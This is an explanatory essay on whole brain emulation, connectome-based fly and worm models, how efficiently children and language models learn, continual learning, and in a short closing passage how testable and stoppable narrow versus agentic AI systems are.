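Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom set out the possible levels of detail in *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008). For each level, they estimated how powerful a computer would need to be to emulate a human brain, and the earliest year in which such a computer would cost a million dollars.

| What the model tracks | Operations per second | Memory (terabytes) | Earliest year |
|---|---|---|---|
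| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 10² | 2008 |
| Pulses of single neurons | 10¹⁸ | 10⁴ | 2019 |
| Electrical behaviour inside each neuron | 10²² | 10⁴ | 2033 |
| Small molecules in each cell | 10²⁵ | 10⁶ | 2044 |
| Proteins in each cell | 10²⁶ | 10⁷ | 2048 |
| States of protein complexes | 10²⁷ | 10⁸ | 2052 |
| Positions of protein complexes | 10³⁰ | 10⁹ | 2063 |
| Random behaviour of single molecules | 10⁴³ | 10¹⁴ | 2111 |

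The dates cover only computers, not the technology to scan a brain in such detail. They range from 2008 to 2111, so a forecast for emulation depends far more on which level turns out to be necessary than on how fast computers improve.

At the simpler levels, the main obstacles are now memory and the speed of the links between chips, rather than the amount of arithmetic. For a mouse brain made of simplified neurons, Zanichelli and colleagues estimate about 10¹⁴ operations per second and one to two terabytes of memory. A single recent AI chip can do that much arithmetic, but it holds at most 288 gigabytes, so modellers would have to split the brain across four to seven chips and pass signals between them.

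Whether the simpler levels are good enough depends partly on how much happens inside one neuron. Sardi and colleagues (2017), working with neurons grown in a dish, found some of the evidence that a neuron has several thresholds instead of one. In *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2021) trained artificial networks to imitate a very detailed computer model of one neuron from a rat's cortex. They needed a network five to eight layers deep. When they removed one type of receptor from the model, a network with a single hidden layer was enough.

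These results make it risky to treat a cortical neuron as one unit of an artificial network, but they don't show how detailed an emulation has to be. Neurons in a dish lack their normal surroundings, and Beniaguev and colleagues were imitating a model of a neuron, which may itself be wrong. Some of the complexity may make little difference to what a large group of neurons does together. Finding out requires a working emulation that can be simplified step by step until it fails.

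### What a wiring map leaves out

A connectome gives the number of synapses between two neurons but not how strong they are. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, adds that it omits the delay at each synapse and the electrical properties of each neuron. These missing properties can change what a circuit does. Suppose a neuron receives ten synapses from a neuron that excites it and ten from one that inhibits it. If all the synapses are equally strong, the two inputs cancel when they arrive together. If the excitatory synapses are twice as strong, the neuron may fire, even though the connectome is the same.

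The roundworm *C. elegans* is the best evidence that these gaps matter. It has about 300 neurons, and researchers published a map of its wiring in 1986 after some fifteen years of work. If a map were enough, somebody should have emulated the worm long ago. In an experiment described by Zanichelli and colleagues, Randi and colleagues stimulated neurons in the worm's head one at a time with light and recorded how the others responded. They measured 23,433 pairs of neurons and found that signals often travelled differently from what they would have expected from the wiring.

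Part of the reason is that neurons also communicate by releasing chemicals that drift to cells they don't touch. The worm's genes encode more than 300 of these signalling molecules, called neuropeptides, and researchers have identified 461 matching pairs of peptides and receptors. A neuropeptide's effects can last seconds or hours. None of the worm simulations that Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed included neuropeptides.

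A connectome is also a snapshot of a changing brain. To keep learning, an emulation needs rules for when synapses strengthen, weaken, appear or disappear. Without them, it might respond well for a few seconds but could never remember a new face.

The missing rules and strengths probably matter more for people than for flies. Mineault points out that fly brains vary little from one fly to the next, and that much of what they do comes directly from the wiring. For example, one ring of neurons in the fly brain works as a compass because its connections move a patch of activity around the ring as the fly turns. In mammals, much of what the cortex does comes from learning instead.

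Supporters of emulation can reply that the missing information is physically present in the brain, so better methods could record it. One method, expansion microscopy, makes preserved tissue swell until an ordinary light microscope can show its synapses, and researchers can label proteins in the same tissue. Kang and colleagues have labelled more than twenty proteins in a single sample of mouse brain this way. If scientists learn to work out a synapse's strength from its size and proteins, they could read it from dead tissue. Nobody can do this reliably yet, partly because it is unclear which of a cell's thousands of proteins to measure.

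Researchers can also estimate the missing connection strengths and cell properties by fitting a model to recordings of brain activity, but many different combinations of these values can produce the same activity. A model can therefore match the recordings with the wrong values and make wrong predictions when conditions change. To rule out wrong combinations, researchers have to interfere with the living brain, for instance by silencing a neuron, and check that doing the same to the model has the same effect.

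### The fruit fly

The fruit fly has the most complete neural map of any animal for its size. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2026), published in September, maps the wiring of an adult male's brain and nerve cord, the fly's counterpart to a spinal cord. UKRI's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience* gives the total as 166,700 neurons, and *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) reports 125 million synaptic connections. Reconstructing them took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*, although software did most of the tracing. Because the map includes the nerve cord, modellers can follow signals from the senses through the brain and out towards the muscles.

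The best-known model of a fly brain uses an earlier map, of a female's brain without the nerve cord. Philip Shiu and colleagues (2024) gave more than 127,000 neurons the same leaky integrate-and-fire rule, with the same threshold and timing for all of them. The effect of neuron j on neuron i was

w_ij = s_j × W × A_ij

where A_ij is the number of synapses, and s_j is +1 if neuron j excites other neurons and −1 if it inhibits them. Other researchers had predicted the signs from the chemical that each neuron appeared to release. If a neuron has 30 exciting synapses from one neighbour and 20 inhibiting synapses from another, a pulse from the first pushes it up by 30W and a pulse from the second pushes it down by 20W. W is the same for every synapse in the brain and was the only number that Shiu and colleagues fitted. They chose it so that firing the fly's sugar-sensing neurons 100 times a second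 would drive a motor neuron for extending the mouthparts to about 80% of its maximum rate.

With that one number set, Shiu and colleagues activated or silenced other neurons in the model and compared the results with experiments on real flies. The model agreed with 91% of 164 results, most of them about feeding and antennal grooming. It also predicted that a little-understood group of taste neurons would suppress feeding, and the experiments supported this. These results are strong evidence that the wiring alone accounts for much of how the two circuits work, because the researchers had so little freedom to adjust the model.

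This result is weaker evidence about the rest of the brain, because feeding and grooming are reflex-like behaviours that neuroscientists already understood well. How impressive 91% is also depends on how easy the questions were. If most neurons have no effect on feeding, for instance, a model that always predicts "no effect" will be right most of the time. Unlike a living fly's neurons, the model's are silent until stimulated and cannot learn. Shiu and colleagues also left out the direct electrical links between neurons, called gap junctions, and treated dopamine and serotonin as simple excitatory signals.

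In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems connected this brain model to a virtual body. In the company's video, a virtual fly follows a taste towards food, stops to clean off virtual dust, then carries on and eats. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that the body comes from an X-ray scan of a real fly and has 87 joints. A physics program calculates how it moves. Every 15 milliseconds, the software passes information between the body and the brain model. Dust, for example, activates touch neurons in the antennae. The model then calculates which other neurons fire, and if these include certain neurons that carry commands down from the brain, the body starts to groom.

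Eon Systems moves its virtual fly's legs with separate walking programs that had already learned to imitate real flies. The brain model's output determines only when the fly goes forward or turns. The company compares this to predicting a car's path from its steering wheel and pedals without simulating the engine. A real fly has more than a thousand neurons that carry commands out of the brain, but Eon's fly uses only a handful, and the team chose by hand how strongly each of that handful should affect the body. The virtual fly also has a model of the visual system, but Eon Systems calls its activity "somewhat 'decorative'" because it has little influence on what the fly does.

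In its written account, Eon is careful to say that the results don't prove that structure alone is enough to recover a fly's full range of behaviour. It was less careful in its publicity. According to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Eon had announced that it had "uploaded" a fly. Shiu belongs to Eon's team and co-wrote Zanichelli and colleagues' report, so the most detailed descriptions of the work come from people involved in it.

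### A worm's brain in a fly's body

About two weeks after Eon's announcement, Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, responded with an experiment. She and her colleagues built a neural network from the connectome of the roundworm and connected it to a simulated fruit fly. They named the result the "digital sphinx", after the mythical creature with parts from different animals. After they trained it with deep learning, the worm's network made the fly's body walk realistically. The journal *eLife* published the work in August 2026.

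*C. elegans* has no legs and moves by bending its body from side to side. Nothing in its evolution prepared its 300 neurons to coordinate six jointed limbs. The realistic walk therefore came from the training and cannot be a sign that the network reproduced the brain of a walking animal.

A general sketch of such a system shows how training can do this:

h(t+1) = f( A h(t) + E s(t) )

m(t) = D h(t)

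At time t, s is what the body senses, h is the activity of the network, and m is the set of commands to the joints. A is the wiring, f is the rule each neuron follows, and E and D translate between the network and the body. A worm's connectome supplies A but not an E or a D for a fly's legs, so somebody has to choose those or find them by training. If training can adjust E and D freely, they can make up for an unsuitable A, as long as the network keeps enough information about what the body has just sensed. Engineers already use this effect in reservoir computing, where they connect neurons at random, keep those connections fixed and train only D.

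Brunton told The Transmitter that "we need to be really careful in interpreting this kind of work". The sphinx doesn't show that the connectome contributed nothing to Eon's fly, because Eon did not train the brain model to walk. The connectome helped determine when the fly groomed, turned and ate. But the natural movement that probably impressed viewers of the video most came from the trained walking programs. The steps would look just as lifelike if a person steered the body with a joystick.

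The release of the male fly's connectome in September prompted many similar demonstrations on social media, with fly brains apparently playing the games Beat Saber and Doom, controlling robots and trading cryptocurrency. Mineault looked for the code behind them and found that most did not run a full loop from the senses through the brain to movement. The Beat Saber fly's maker said that it had been trained heavily on one piece of music, could not play others and made little use of what it saw. Other projects trained a flexible program on top of the connectome, or let training alter the connections themselves, which in Mineault's view made the connectome "beside the point". He calls building a working loop through an unaltered connectome an unsolved, research-grade problem.

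### What a valid test would measure

Brunton's experiment suggests a control that every demonstration of this kind should include. Researchers could run the same system with the correct wiring, with the connections shuffled at random, and with the wiring of another species, using the same amount of training each time. If the system predicted a fly's actions correctly 90% of the time with the fly's own wiring and 88% with shuffled wiring, then even if the video looked convincing, the map would account for only two percentage points of accuracy.

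In one encouraging comparison of this sort, Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) built a network of about 45,000 neurons from partial maps of the fly's visual system and trained it to detect movement in film clips. They did not train it to match recordings from flies, yet its neurons reproduced known properties of the real ones, such as which direction of movement each type prefers. When they altered the wiring or changed which synapses excite and which inhibit, the match became much worse. In this case the connectome contributed to the match, though the system also needed training.

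A good test would look inside the model as well as at its behaviour. *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (许, 2026) describes a step towards such a test, which Mason McGill of the Janelia research campus presented at a neuroscience conference in November. The researchers connected each of a digital fly's 96 leg muscles to the motor neurons that control it, and likewise connected thousands of bristles and other sensors. When they prompted the digital fly to walk left or right, a group of neurons running from the brain to the nerve cord became active in a pattern similar to the one in living flies. Activating those neurons while the digital fly walked forward made it turn. This model also used machine learning, so a run with shuffled wiring would make the result more convincing.

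Researchers should also interfere with the animal and the model in the same way and see whether they respond alike. In principle this means measuring how each neuron affects every other one, and a fly's brain has about twenty billion pairs of neurons. Pospisil and colleagues propose using the connectome to measure only the pairs that share a synapse, which are about 0.01% of the total, or around two million. This assumes that neurons without a shared synapse have little direct effect on each other, and the worm's drifting chemicals are a reason to doubt that.

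All these tests could show that a model works like a typical fly. But emulation in the strict sense copies one particular brain, and individual flies differ. Even genetically identical flies have their own habits, such as a preference for turning left, that last for days. A true emulation of a left-turning fly should prefer to turn left without anyone adjusting it. To test this, researchers would have to record the fly's habits before preserving its brain. They could then build the model without looking at the recordings and compare its behavior with the fly's. An emulation of a person would have to pass a much harder version of this test by reproducing that person's memories and skills.

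### From the worm to the human brain

Progress becomes much thinner as brains get larger.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | What the models do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | About 300 | Complete for several worms | Crawl in a realistic zigzag towards a chemical |
| Fruit fly | 166,700 | Complete | Predict responses in feeding, grooming and vision |
| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | Imaged and traced by software, with corrections under way | Predict how some eye-movement neurons respond |
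| Mouse | About 70 million | About 0.2% of the brain, mostly uncorrected | Reproduce typical responses in a patch of visual cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | About 0.00007% of the brain | Show that computers can run networks of nearly this size |

The worm remains the best place to find out how much detail a copied brain needs. One current model, BAAIWorm, divides 136 of the worm's neurons into pieces less than two thousandths of a millimetre long and includes 14 kinds of ion channel. It controls a simulated body with 96 muscles, which crawls towards a chemical as a real worm would. Removing the neurons' fine branches, or the connections between neurons, disrupts its forward movement. The model covers fewer than half of the worm's neurons and only one of its many behaviours.

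Zebrafish larvae are transparent, so researchers can watch almost the whole brain at work. One public dataset contains about two hours of activity from more than 70,000 neurons in a single fish. Januszewski and Jain report that their team has released a preliminary version of a dataset that combines activity and wiring from the same animal. With both, scientists can directly test how well a neuron's shape and connections predict what it does. However, the recordings take only about one picture per second, and a zebrafish's fastest neurons can fire many times between pictures.

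That prediction matters because nobody will soon be able to record a whole mammal's brain in the same way. Light scatters in brain tissue, so microscopes can pick out single cells only in the outer 1 to 1.5 millimetres of a mouse's brain. Anyone who wants to emulate a mouse, let alone a person, will have to use dead tissue to work out how most of the neurons behave. If scientists can't learn to do this in fish and flies, larger connectomes won't help much.

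Scientists can already predict some activity in the mouse brain without a map of its wiring. Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on 900 minutes of recordings from the visual cortex of mice watching films, and it predicts how individual neurons will respond to new films. The network is a simulation by Zanichelli and colleagues' definition, since its internal structure doesn't follow the brain's wiring. It is also an example of statistical learning, and it predicts these neurons' responses well.

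The one notable map of the human brain covers a cubic millimetre of cortex. It contains about 16,000 identified cells, and people have fully checked 104 of the neurons. A human brain has about half a million times as many neurons as the male fly. If checking took as long per neuron as it did for the fly, the whole brain would require some 23 million years of labour. At roughly $100 per neuron, as in recent zebrafish work, it would cost $8.6 trillion. Human neurons are larger and more branched than a fish's, which would raise both figures, but better software would lower them.

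Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that imaging a whole mouse brain in five years would take 40 to 50 of the newest electron microscopes, each with 91 beams. The human brain has nearly 3,000 times the volume, so imaging one in five years would take more than 100,000 of these microscopes. The images would fill at least two zettabytes, or two billion terabytes, before compression. Light microscopy could be much faster, but nobody has yet used it to map every connection in a mammal's brain.

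### The forecast of 2030 to 2050

In 2007, Pennachin and Goertzel gave a range of 2030 to 2050 for copying a human brain. They also made a more modest guess that a book on AGI written around 2025 might contain detailed scientific papers on brain simulation. That guess has held up fairly well. Such papers exist, but they are about worms, flies and fragments of mouse brain, and none describes a system with general intelligence.

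Earlier predictions about copying the mammalian brain were too optimistic. In 2009 Henry Markram, who led the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland, said that people could build a detailed, functional artificial human brain within ten years. Fifteen years later the project's main model covered 36 cubic millimetres of a rat's cortex, with 4.2 million neurons. The project had no map of the real connections, so it placed computer-generated neurons in a virtual block of tissue, connected those whose branches came close together, and then removed connections until their density matched measurements.

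The largest complete connectome grew from about 300 neurons in 1986 to 166,700 in 2026, doubling about every four and a half years. Reaching the human brain's 86 billion neurons would take another 19 doublings, so a rough projection at that rate puts a human connectome in about 2109. Progress has been faster lately. The record in 2020 was a map of part of a fly's brain with 25,000 neurons, and the record has since doubled every 2.2 years on average. At that rate, a human map would arrive in about 2068. To finish by 2050, researchers would have to double the record every 15 months for 24 years.

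These dates come from very few maps, and a single new method could change them. AI has already reduced the cost of tracing a neuron, and the latest tracing software makes far fewer errors than earlier software. If AI also takes over the checking, it will remove the largest share of the human labour. More money and people would also help. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation.

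But a human connectome would only be the start of a human emulation. Researchers would still have to add the connection strengths, chemicals and learning rules that a wiring map leaves out, and most of those have been missing for the worm for forty years. Pennachin and Goertzel's range now looks too early for the atomic copy it was meant for, and optimistic even for a much coarser one. A working emulation of a worm or fly that passed the tests for a particular animal would be a good reason to revise that judgement, because it would show how much detail a copy needs.

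## How efficiently brains and trained models learn

Supporters of copying the brain also argue, without relying on fly simulations, that people learn more than models do from less data and energy. A child learns to talk after hearing a tiny fraction of the number of words used to train a language model, with a brain that runs on about 20 watts. The size of the difference depends on whether one counts words, computing or energy, and on whether one compares a newborn with an untrained model or an adult with a trained one.

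### Words heard and words read

*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) puts the number of words a child has encountered by age 13 at 100 million, with a range of 50 to 200 million. *Once Upon a Time* (2025) gives a higher range, from 100 million to a billion. The leading developers rarely say how much text they use, but Meta said that it trained Llama 3.1, an open model from 2024, on more than 15 trillion tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model predicts. At 1.3 tokens to a word, that is about 11.5 trillion words, or 115,000 times the 100 million estimated for a 13-year-old. The highest and lowest estimates for the child give ratios of about 11,000 and 230,000. Reading 11.5 trillion words at 250 words a minute, without stopping, would take nearly 90,000 years.

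Part of the extra text pays for breadth, since no 13-year-old knows the tax law of forty countries. But models also seem to learn ordinary words differently from children. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, used parents' reports on 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months. In Frank's model, the odds that a child says a particular word are

odds = c × t^κ

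where t is the child's age and c depends on the child and the word. If κ were 1, every hour of listening would be worth the same, and doubling a child's age would double the odds. The estimates for five groups of children run from 10.6 to 13.3, so doubling the age multiplies the odds by more than 1,500. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while an older child can pick up "ibex" from a few mentions at the zoo. Frank also trained small language models on up to 24 million words of speech from recordings of families, and their κ stayed close to 1.

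Children's language learning speeds up partly because they are growing up. Their memory improves, they process speech faster, and they become more willing to talk, which researchers relying on parents' reports can't distinguish from knowing more words. Frank also thinks children learn how to learn, using the words and grammar they already know to work out new ones.

### What a model learns from a child's share of text

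The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly contest that began in 2023, tests how well a model can learn language from about as many words as a child encounters. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) sets out the 2026 rules. Entrants train a model on less than 100 million words, or less than 10 million in a smaller division, and the model may go through its text up to ten times. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) describes such repetition as an advantage over a child, who hears each sentence only once.

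The small models do best on grammar. The standard test, BLiMP, uses pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, and a model scores a point when it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best English score in the 2026 contest was 80.75% in early May. *Reading Without a Reader* found almost the same score, 80.5%, for Pythia-410M, an ordinary language model trained on about 300 billion tokens. The contestants therefore matched Pythia's score with less than a two-thousandth of the text, but unlike Pythia's makers, they designed their models with BLiMP in mind.

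Small models do much worse on tasks that require tracking a situation or knowledge of how the physical world works. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives scores for ten of the best entries in the 10-million-word division as of 8 September.

| Test | What the model has to do | Scores | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | Prefer the grammatical sentence | 67–73% | 50% |
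| Entity Tracking | Say what is where after several moves | 17–29% | About 20% |
| GlobalPIQA | Judge everyday physical actions | 36–41% | 37.5% |

Results in the 100-million-word division are not much better. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) describes the entry that scored highest in that division on EWoK, a test of basic world knowledge. That entry scored 59.5%, compared with 50% for guessing.

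The top entry in the smaller division came from Qiushi Engine, an AI system at Zhejiang University that ran the research itself, from reading the literature to designing and analysing the experiments. The entry averaged 42.25 over nine tests, compared with 41.80 for the best entry from any other team. These averages combine very different measures, including how well a model predicts human reading times, so they are not percentages of English understood.

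Imitating childhood has done little to improve these results. Many contestants have tried giving their models simple sentences before complicated ones, but Bazin and colleagues report that ordering the text by hand doesn't consistently help. Child-directed speech has had mixed effects too, and one winning model in 2025 used none. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the most effective entries changed the network's design or what it had to predict. One winner, for example, concentrated its training on the words the model was worst at predicting.

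Models trained on a child-sized amount of text are also poor at learning a new task from examples in a prompt. Charpentier and colleagues found that 100 million words were too few for this ability to develop reliably. They cite earlier work in which the parts of a network that support the ability formed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training.

### Sights, sounds and evolution

Counting only words may exaggerate how much less data children need than models, because a child also sees, hears and touches things. LeCun has roughly estimated how much data a child receives through the eyes. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 58 million seconds. The two optic nerves together have about two million fibres. If each fibre carries one byte a second, the child has received about 10¹⁴ bytes, roughly twice the size of Llama 3.1's training text at four bytes per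 token. The rate per fibre is a guess and could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

However, bytes are a poor measure of how much information a learner can use. Most of what a child sees in one second is the same as in the second before, while text is a condensed record of what people found worth saying. Children born blind also learn to talk fluently, so learning language does not depend on sight.

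Experiments with pictures have not settled the matter. No entry in BabyLM's 2024 division for text with images beat the organisers' own models. The only entry in 2025 scored 26.7 on the visual tests, compared with 49.3 and 49.7 for the organisers' models. Charpentier and colleagues think that the ready-made image data they supplied may have held contestants back. Captioned photographs are also a poor substitute for handling objects and seeing what happens to them. *Baby Scale* (2026) provides indirect evidence that the senses matter, from models trained on transcripts of what individual children heard in videos of their daily lives. With more of this text, the models improved acceptably in grammar, but in meaning and knowledge of the world they improved less than models trained on synthetic text. This would be expected if children get much of this knowledge by looking and touching, though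 the transcripts may simply be less informative than text written for the purpose.

The other common reply is that evolution did some of the learning in advance. Noam Chomsky argued that the speech children hear fits infinitely many grammars, so children must be born with constraints that rule most of them out. Ordinary language models have no such constraints built in, but the BabyLM results show that they can still learn a good deal of grammar from 100 million words. Bazin and colleagues stress that these models generally stay below human level, which is consistent with children having some innate help.

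The genome limits how much evolution can help a brain learn. It has about three billion letters, each of which can store two bits, so it holds at most 750 megabytes. The largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion weights and takes up about 800 gigabytes. The genome therefore cannot encode anything like a finished set of connection strengths, and people certainly do not inherit knowledge of English or calculus. It could encode a plan for growing a brain and good rules for learning. Chollet's measure of intelligence divides by prior knowledge to account for this kind of inheritance. A strict comparison would also have to account for what language models inherit from the decades in which engineers tried out network designs and kept the ones that worked.

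Both replies make the child's learning less surprising, but neither shows engineers how to train a model on so little data. If the child's advantage comes from rules that evolved, that is a reason to look for them in the brain.

### How much computing a brain does

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, judged it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations per second are enough to do what a brain does, given the right software. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so at that rate a brain performs about 10²⁴ operations in its first thirty years. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. On these estimates, training a model just under that limit took about a hundred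 times as many operations as a brain performs in its first thirty years. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) says that Kaplan's figure includes reinforcement learning as well as text prediction. A reply to that post points out that Anthropic's largest models may have used more.

The figure for the brain is very uncertain. Carlsmith's preferred method multiplies the number of signals that pass through synapses each second by the number of operations needed to reproduce the effect of each one. Both numbers are rough, and the results range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. A second method takes a part of the brain whose job computers can already do fairly well, such as early vision, and scales up the computation they use to the whole brain. Carlsmith gives it less weight because it is unclear how much of that job the computers do. A third method uses physics to set an upper limit. Erasing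 one bit at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so the brain's 20 watts can power at most about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. Carlsmith thinks there is less than a 10% chance that matching the brain takes more than 10²¹ operations per second.

| Operations per second that match a brain | Over 30 years | 10²⁶ operations compared with this |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10²² | 10,000 times as many |
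| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 100 times as many |
| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | The same |
| 10²¹ | 10³⁰ | One ten-thousandth |

Within the range Carlsmith finds plausible, the model uses either far more computing than the person or about the same amount. The gap in computing is probably much smaller than the gap in words, so the brain does more computing for each word it hears. At 10¹⁵ operations per second, a 13-year-old's brain has done about 4 × 10¹⁵ operations for every word the child has met. Meta's figures for Llama 3.1 come to about 3 × 10¹² operations per word, roughly a thousandth as many. Most of the brain's work has nothing to do with language, so this is only weak evidence that computing can make up for scarce data. But in BabyLM's text-only divisions in 2025, Charpentier and colleagues found no strong relationship between the amount of computing a team used and its score.

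### Forecasting AI from the size of the brain

Some researchers have used numbers like these to predict when general intelligence will arrive. Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil estimated when computers would match the brain's computing power. But as Carlsmith notes, a fast computer is useless without the right software. Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried to address this objection in 2020 by estimating when people could afford to *train* a sufficiently capable system. Cotra used several biological quantities as possible guides to how much computation training would take. The lowest was a human lifetime of learning, about 10²⁴ operations, and the highest was all the computing done by nervous systems over the course of evolution, about 10⁴¹. Between them were estimates for training a network with roughly the computing power of a brain. Weighing these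 together, Cotra estimated a 50% chance of AI that transforms the economy by around 2050, and later moved the date to about 2040.

Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected this approach in a 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He argued that brains and AI systems use computing so differently that knowing how much one needs is almost no help in estimating how much the other needs. He pointed out that a brain runs on 20 watts, yet nobody would predict that general intelligence will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. The amount of computing that AI needs also falls whenever somebody finds a better method, and nobody can know in advance when that will happen.

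Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, defended Cotra's forecast. It covered a very wide range of possible computing requirements and allowed for methods to need less computing over time. It did not assume that an AI system would work like a brain or need the same amount of computing. Karnofsky thought the forecast was most useful as a loose upper limit on the arrival date. If people could eventually afford enough computing to succeed by brute force, better ideas would only bring that date forward.

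Later events partly support both sides. Models with very broad abilities have appeared at around 10²⁶ operations, much closer to the human-lifetime figure than to the evolutionary one. This only weakly supports brain-based forecasting, because the lifetime figure could be off by a factor of a hundred in either direction. Yudkowsky was right that methods matter as much as quantities. In IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, attributes many recent gains in ability to better algorithms as well as more computing. If so, a forecaster who knew exactly how many operations a brain performs would still have missed much of what happened. This criticism weakens Cotra's dates more than Karnofsky's upper limit.

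### Energy

A brain that uses 20 watts consumes about 5,300 kilowatt-hours in thirty years. Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1 model for about 31 million chip-hours on chips rated at 700 watts, which comes to about 21.6 million kilowatt-hours, excluding cooling. That is enough energy to run about 4,100 brains for thirty years. This estimate assumes the chips ran at maximum power, but the error is unlikely to be large enough to change the comparison.

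Training happens once, however, and then everyone can use the result, whereas parents and teachers have to start again with every child. Carlsmith cites an image classifier that took about a billion times as many operations to train as it needs to classify one picture. If 100 million people use a model, its training uses about 0.2 kilowatt-hours per person, which is what a brain uses in eleven hours.

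Running a trained model can also take little energy. Google reported in August 2025 that the median text request to its Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours, including energy for cooling and idle machines. A brain uses that much in 43 seconds, which is less time than most people would need to write a useful reply. Agents that work on a program for hours and models that reason at length before answering use far more. The brain is clearly the more efficient learner, but a trained model may already use less energy than a person for short written tasks.

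### Why deployed models stop learning

People keep learning as they work, but most language models do not, because developers fix the weights before release. A model can use what it reads within a conversation, but its weights are the same when the next conversation begins. One practical reason for fixing the weights is that millions of people share them, so a lesson from one user would affect all the others, even if it were a false lesson from someone who wanted to do damage. Giving every user separate weights would be expensive.

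The deeper reason is forgetting. A network trained on something new often gets worse at what it could do before, because the same weights store both. For example, suppose a unit with two weights outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its old task is to output 2 when both inputs are 1. Weights of 1 and 1 do this. The new task is to output 3 when the inputs are 1 and 0. Training on the new task alone raises w₁ to 3 and leaves w₂ at 1, because w₂ doesn't affect the output when its input is 0. The unit now gets the new task right but outputs 4 on the old one. Weights of 3 and −1 would have solved both tasks, but nothing measured the error on the old one during the new training.

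The simplest remedy is rehearsal, mixing old examples in with the new ones. In the two-weight case, training then reaches weights of 3 and −1. Rehearsal also works well in large networks, but developers have to keep the old data and train on it again. Another method penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. A third stores new knowledge separately, as Monty does with each object it learns.

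Researchers at Meta and elsewhere tested a version of separate storage in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025). They gave a language model a large bank of memory slots, only a few of which are active for each input. To teach it new facts, they changed only the slots that those facts used much more than ordinary text did. The model's score on a set of general questions fell by 11% afterwards, compared with 89% when they taught a model the same facts by adjusting all its weights.

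Yang and colleagues describe another approach from 2026. Their system, Qiushi Engine, gave its BabyLM model extra practice in using distant clues in a passage, while also training it to keep its old predictions on ordinary text. In both runs, the model's average score across nine tests was slightly higher than with ordinary further training. The system also found that, in controlled tasks, a network could regain its score on familiar items and still be unable to apply the same skill to new ones. A test of forgetting that reuses old questions can miss this loss.

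These methods reduce forgetting over limited amounts of new training. None has yet been shown to let a large model learn from its users for years, as an employee learns a job. Developers mostly work around this by having models keep written notes, like the rule files of the small system that played ARC-AGI-3. Notes work well for facts and explicit rules, but less well for skills that improve with practice and are hard to put into words, such as judging from a colleague's tone that a plan is in trouble. The model also has to find and reread its notes each time it needs them.

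### Bach's objection

Joscha Bach thinks the amount of data and computing power that today's systems need is a sign that they are not truly intelligent. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not have to take in the whole internet, or use vast computing power for even the simplest query. It would be more compact than a human brain, and would learn and reason better after having "read far less than us".

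The complaint about simple queries is weaker than the one about data, because a short answer takes so little energy. The 100,000-fold difference in data is too large to explain entirely by eyesight and genes. But Bach's standard is also higher than human level. It requires a system to have read less than people have, so an exact copy of a human brain would fail it too.

Bach's objection applies to how models first acquire their abilities. Once trained, they can learn some new things faster than people, as GPT-6 Astra did with unfamiliar games. That comparison is fair because an adult player also draws on decades of experience. It is also fair to compare a newborn with a network that has random weights, and in that case the child learns far more efficiently.

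Which comparison matters depends on what the system is for. Someone who wants help with law or programming can use a model that a developer has already trained, and need not care how long the training took. Data efficiency matters much more where little text exists or the system has to learn a skill that nobody has recorded. It would also matter to everyone if developers ran out of useful text before their models had learned everything people want from them. The brain is still the best evidence that a much more data-efficient learner is possible, but the BabyLM contestants have found that copying the outward features of childhood does not produce one.

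## Which systems are easier to test and control

People also choose between kinds of AI by how well they can test a system before using it and stop it if something goes wrong. Narrow systems do well on both counts. A tumour detector, for example, takes in a scan and outputs a number. Its makers can test it on scans like those it will be used on and count its mistakes. Because it only outputs a number, it can't send an email or move money, and a doctor can overrule it if the number is wrong.

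Even a narrow system can pass every test and still fail many times in use. If a system fails on a share p of cases, its chance of passing n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls below 5% once p is more than about 3/n. A thousand tests without a failure therefore show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 0.3%, which still allows up to about 3,000 failures in a million uses. A tumour detector's tests at least resemble its use, barring distribution shift, and every failure is of a known kind. When a system can write programs, run them and browse the web, nobody can draw a fair sample of the situations it will meet or list the ways it could go wrong, so a thousand tests without a failure are much weaker evidence.

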